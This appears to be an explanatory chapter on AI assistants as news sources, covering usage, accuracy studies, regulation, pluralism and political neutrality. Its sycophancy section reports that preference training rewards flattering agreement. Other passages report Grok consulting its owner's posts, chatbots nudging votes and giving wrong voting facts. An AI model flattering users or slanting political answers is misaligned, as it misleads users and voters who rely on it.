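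An assistant filters twice. Its search tool picks the pages, much as a platform picks candidate posts, and the model then decides which facts from those pages to include and how to word them. Links let the resident check what the paragraph says, but they do little to help find what it leaves out. Unlike a feed, an assistant can answer questions about its selection, such as what else the council voted on. Asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

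### How many people get news this way?

The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call them their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from outside the richest countries, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

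Asking AI about elections is more sensitive. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That 10% of adults could affect a close race if their assistants all leaned the same way.

Across 27 countries, a little under half of the people who used chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. They made up 4% of all respondents, because only 9% used chatbots for news. For search engines, 19% of all respondents said they always or often click through. People may overstate how often they check.

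### How accurate are the answers?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, an AI model wrote multiple-choice questions about new BBC stories in six languages, 2,100 questions in total. The best four chatbots each answered more than 90% correctly, led by Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%.

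But real users don't supply five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Subtle false assumptions, such as a user might make by misremembering a story, reduced accuracy more. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored only 19–70% on questions containing such an error.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

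The two results are compatible. A chatbot can pick the right option and still cite the wrong page, and Google had newer models by 2026. The broadcasters also compete with assistants for an audience, which may have made their journalists stricter. But the journalists could judge whether an answer lacked context because they knew the stories, and most people who ask an assistant about the news don't know them.

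Just before the 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Voting rules are especially hard for chatbots to get right. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places vary between American states, counties and even precincts. An answer that is right in one county could make a voter in the next one miss a deadline.

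### Who controls the answer?

The company that makes an assistant trains the model, chooses the search tool and writes the instructions that apply before a user types anything. In July 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. In *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, Peter (2025) points out that this shows how useful such a system could be for propaganda, whether or not anybody intended it.

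Users can control an AI assistant more directly than most feeds. They can ask it for local news, the opposing case or only official documents. They can also switch assistants without losing touch with their friends, so the network effects that protect Facebook are much weaker for assistants. But whatever users ask for, the assistant can't retrieve a page that its search tool doesn't find.

Outsiders can do more with models that developers release for anyone to modify. Peter suggests that a coalition of doctors could adapt one to give reliable vaccine information, at far less cost than training a new model. The adapted model would still keep much of what the original had learned, including its mistakes, and the doctors would have to pay for computers to run it.

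### What do governments demand?

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers of these models may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

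The White House budget office (OMB) followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which told agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documentation and a way to report biased answers, and may ask for the results of political bias tests. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

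The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, then drafted a standard contract clause. The budget office had left DEI out of its wording of the neutrality principle, but the March 2026 draft named it again, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). That draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance. A June draft required them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft also exempted models embedded in common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, and the public had until 3 August to comment.

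The order's neutrality principle is hardly neutral, because its example of dogma is one side's beliefs. A company afraid of losing a contract will pay attention to what the current administration dislikes. The order limits the damage by covering only government purchases and letting companies meet the principle by disclosing their instructions or test results. But a company might find it cheaper to adjust the model it sells to everyone than to maintain a separate federal version, and then the public would get the government's preferences too.

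China regulates AI assistants directly. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". As with recommendation algorithms, influential services must register, and they must also pass a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should test models on one list of questions to refuse and another to answer. A model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse every political question.

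### One question, three kinds of pluralism

If neither the company nor the government should decide what an assistant says about a political dispute, the assistant needs a way to handle disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways in *Position*. Suppose a town is deciding whether to ban cars from its main street, and 50% of residents want a ban, 30% oppose one and 20% want it only at weekends.

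| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | Its answer about the street |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the case for a ban, for no ban and for a weekend ban |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflects a view the user chooses | Gives a user who asks for the shopkeepers' view an argument about deliveries and lost customers |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Out of 100 replies, about 50 back a ban, 30 oppose it and 20 favour weekends |

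Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The approach suits advice, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. A popular claim with little evidence could therefore qualify, and they acknowledge the danger of false balance.

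Steerable pluralism suits people who know which perspective they want from an assistant. The assistant's designers must decide which perspectives to forbid, and an assistant that speaks for a group, such as shopkeepers, may reduce its members to a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each opinion about as often as people hold it, is useful for simulating an opinion poll but odd in an assistant. Each resident would get one opinion, without knowing that a neighbour had got a different one. This resembles spreading people across different filters, whereas an Overton answer, which presents the range of reasonable views, resembles giving each person a mixture of filters. One company would control the assistant in either case.

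Sorensen (2025) finds in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that the usual methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at reflecting individual judgments and at producing varied answers. A new training method improved both while still teaching the models to follow instructions.

### Can an assistant be politically neutral?

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models moved people up to two percentage points towards Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. But Stray argues that neutrality should not mean a ban on persuasion, even about how to vote, because people should sometimes change their minds and a model trained to prevent that would have to hide good arguments from them.

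Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view, not whether they agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal on every side.

Suppose researchers test four answers about the car ban:

| Answer | Supporters of a ban who approve | Opponents who approve |
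|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 80% | 15% |
| Gives both cases briefly | 55% | 55% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 70% | 60% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 20% | 20% |

If approval must be exactly equal, the brief answer is the better choice, even though both sides prefer the detailed one. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour the detailed answer because at least 60% of each side approve of it. That version makes more sense. It is close to the bridging score described earlier, except that people are asked about fair treatment instead of whether they like a post.

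Somebody still has to decide which sides count. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, and warns that manipulators could make a fringe view look widespread. Even the best answer might satisfy only a fifth of each side on the most heated subjects. The method also requires survey results, or a model that predicts them, for a huge number of questions. It is most useful as a default for users who haven't asked for a particular perspective.

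### What if people prefer to hear that they are right?

A steerable assistant can end up merely agreeing with its user. In *The UnPopulist*'s panel discussion *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Clay Shirky of New York University blames a common training method in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People like hearing that they are right, so training on their preferences rewards flattery.

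Competition may not fix this. Shirky says that when OpenAI released a less flattering ChatGPT in 2025, users objected so strongly that within 72 hours the company promised to bring the old version back. Users may have missed the old version's warmth more than its agreement, but a rival that contradicts people could still lose customers.

An assistant could reduce the risk by stating which perspective it has adopted and offering the best opposing argument. It should also apply a chosen perspective only to judgments. A shopkeeper can reasonably ask for arguments against the ban, but should get the same accident figures as a cyclist.

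### Do many assistants make a real portfolio?

Several large developers make assistants, and these assistants cite different sources, so they might offer the variety that the portfolio argument needs. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude and both OpenAI models almost never did.

Different sources sometimes produced the same mistakes. Every chatbot did worst on Hindi questions, with an average of 79% correct compared with 89–91% in the other languages, and chatbots from all four companies gave similar wrong answers. For example, one BBC Hindi story said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but search tools tended to find English-language pages that gave 10–12%. Using a second assistant gives little protection against such mistakes if both rely on the same English pages.

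Broader tests give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The political quizzes that Stray cites also placed most models, from many developers, on the libertarian left. This suggests that different developers' models may share a political slant as well as factual errors, though quiz answers don't show how a model treats a real user's question.

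For a rough calculation, suppose someone asks two assistants the same question and trusts them when they agree. Suppose also that each assistant is wrong on 10% of questions, and that each question has four possible wrong answers.

| | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.25% | 3% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.3% | 3.4% |

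The right-hand column uses the 60% figure and is based on the assumption that the second assistant is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. Asking a second assistant still helps, since an answer both give is wrong 3.4% of the time, compared with 10% for one assistant alone. But that shared answer is about eleven times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the assistants' errors were unrelated.

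Use of AI assistants is also concentrated. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. As with feeds, assistants with separate search indexes and training data would protect people better than more brands sharing the same ones.

### May a website block someone's assistant?

An assistant can also read a person's feed for them, skipping the insults and summarising the rest. Like a browser extension, it sees only what the platform delivers. It also needs the website to give it access.

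Some publishers already refuse to let certain assistants use their work. The BBC asks many AI companies' programs not to access its site and has threatened to sue Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. Some chatbots never cite the BBC, and Suzgun and colleagues think this is partly because those chatbots obey such restrictions. They also mention a British analysis that found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers about UK news. Publishers have a fair complaint, because an assistant that summarises their reporting may take their readers. But when a trusted source blocks an assistant, the assistant's users lose that source, usually without knowing.

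The dispute is sharper when the assistant logs in as the user. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant could shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon and ordered a preliminary ban, reasoning that the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The judge's reasoning resembles the Power Ventures decision on Facebook accounts, and it would also apply to an assistant that reads a feed.

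Platforms have good reasons to want assistants to identify themselves, since a hijacked assistant could empty an account or copy friends' private posts. But an assistant that identifies itself is easy to block, and a platform may block it just to keep people seeing its advertisements. A fair law would require assistants to identify themselves and do only what the user asked, and would require large platforms to admit all assistants that meet published security standards, including those that compete with the platforms' own.
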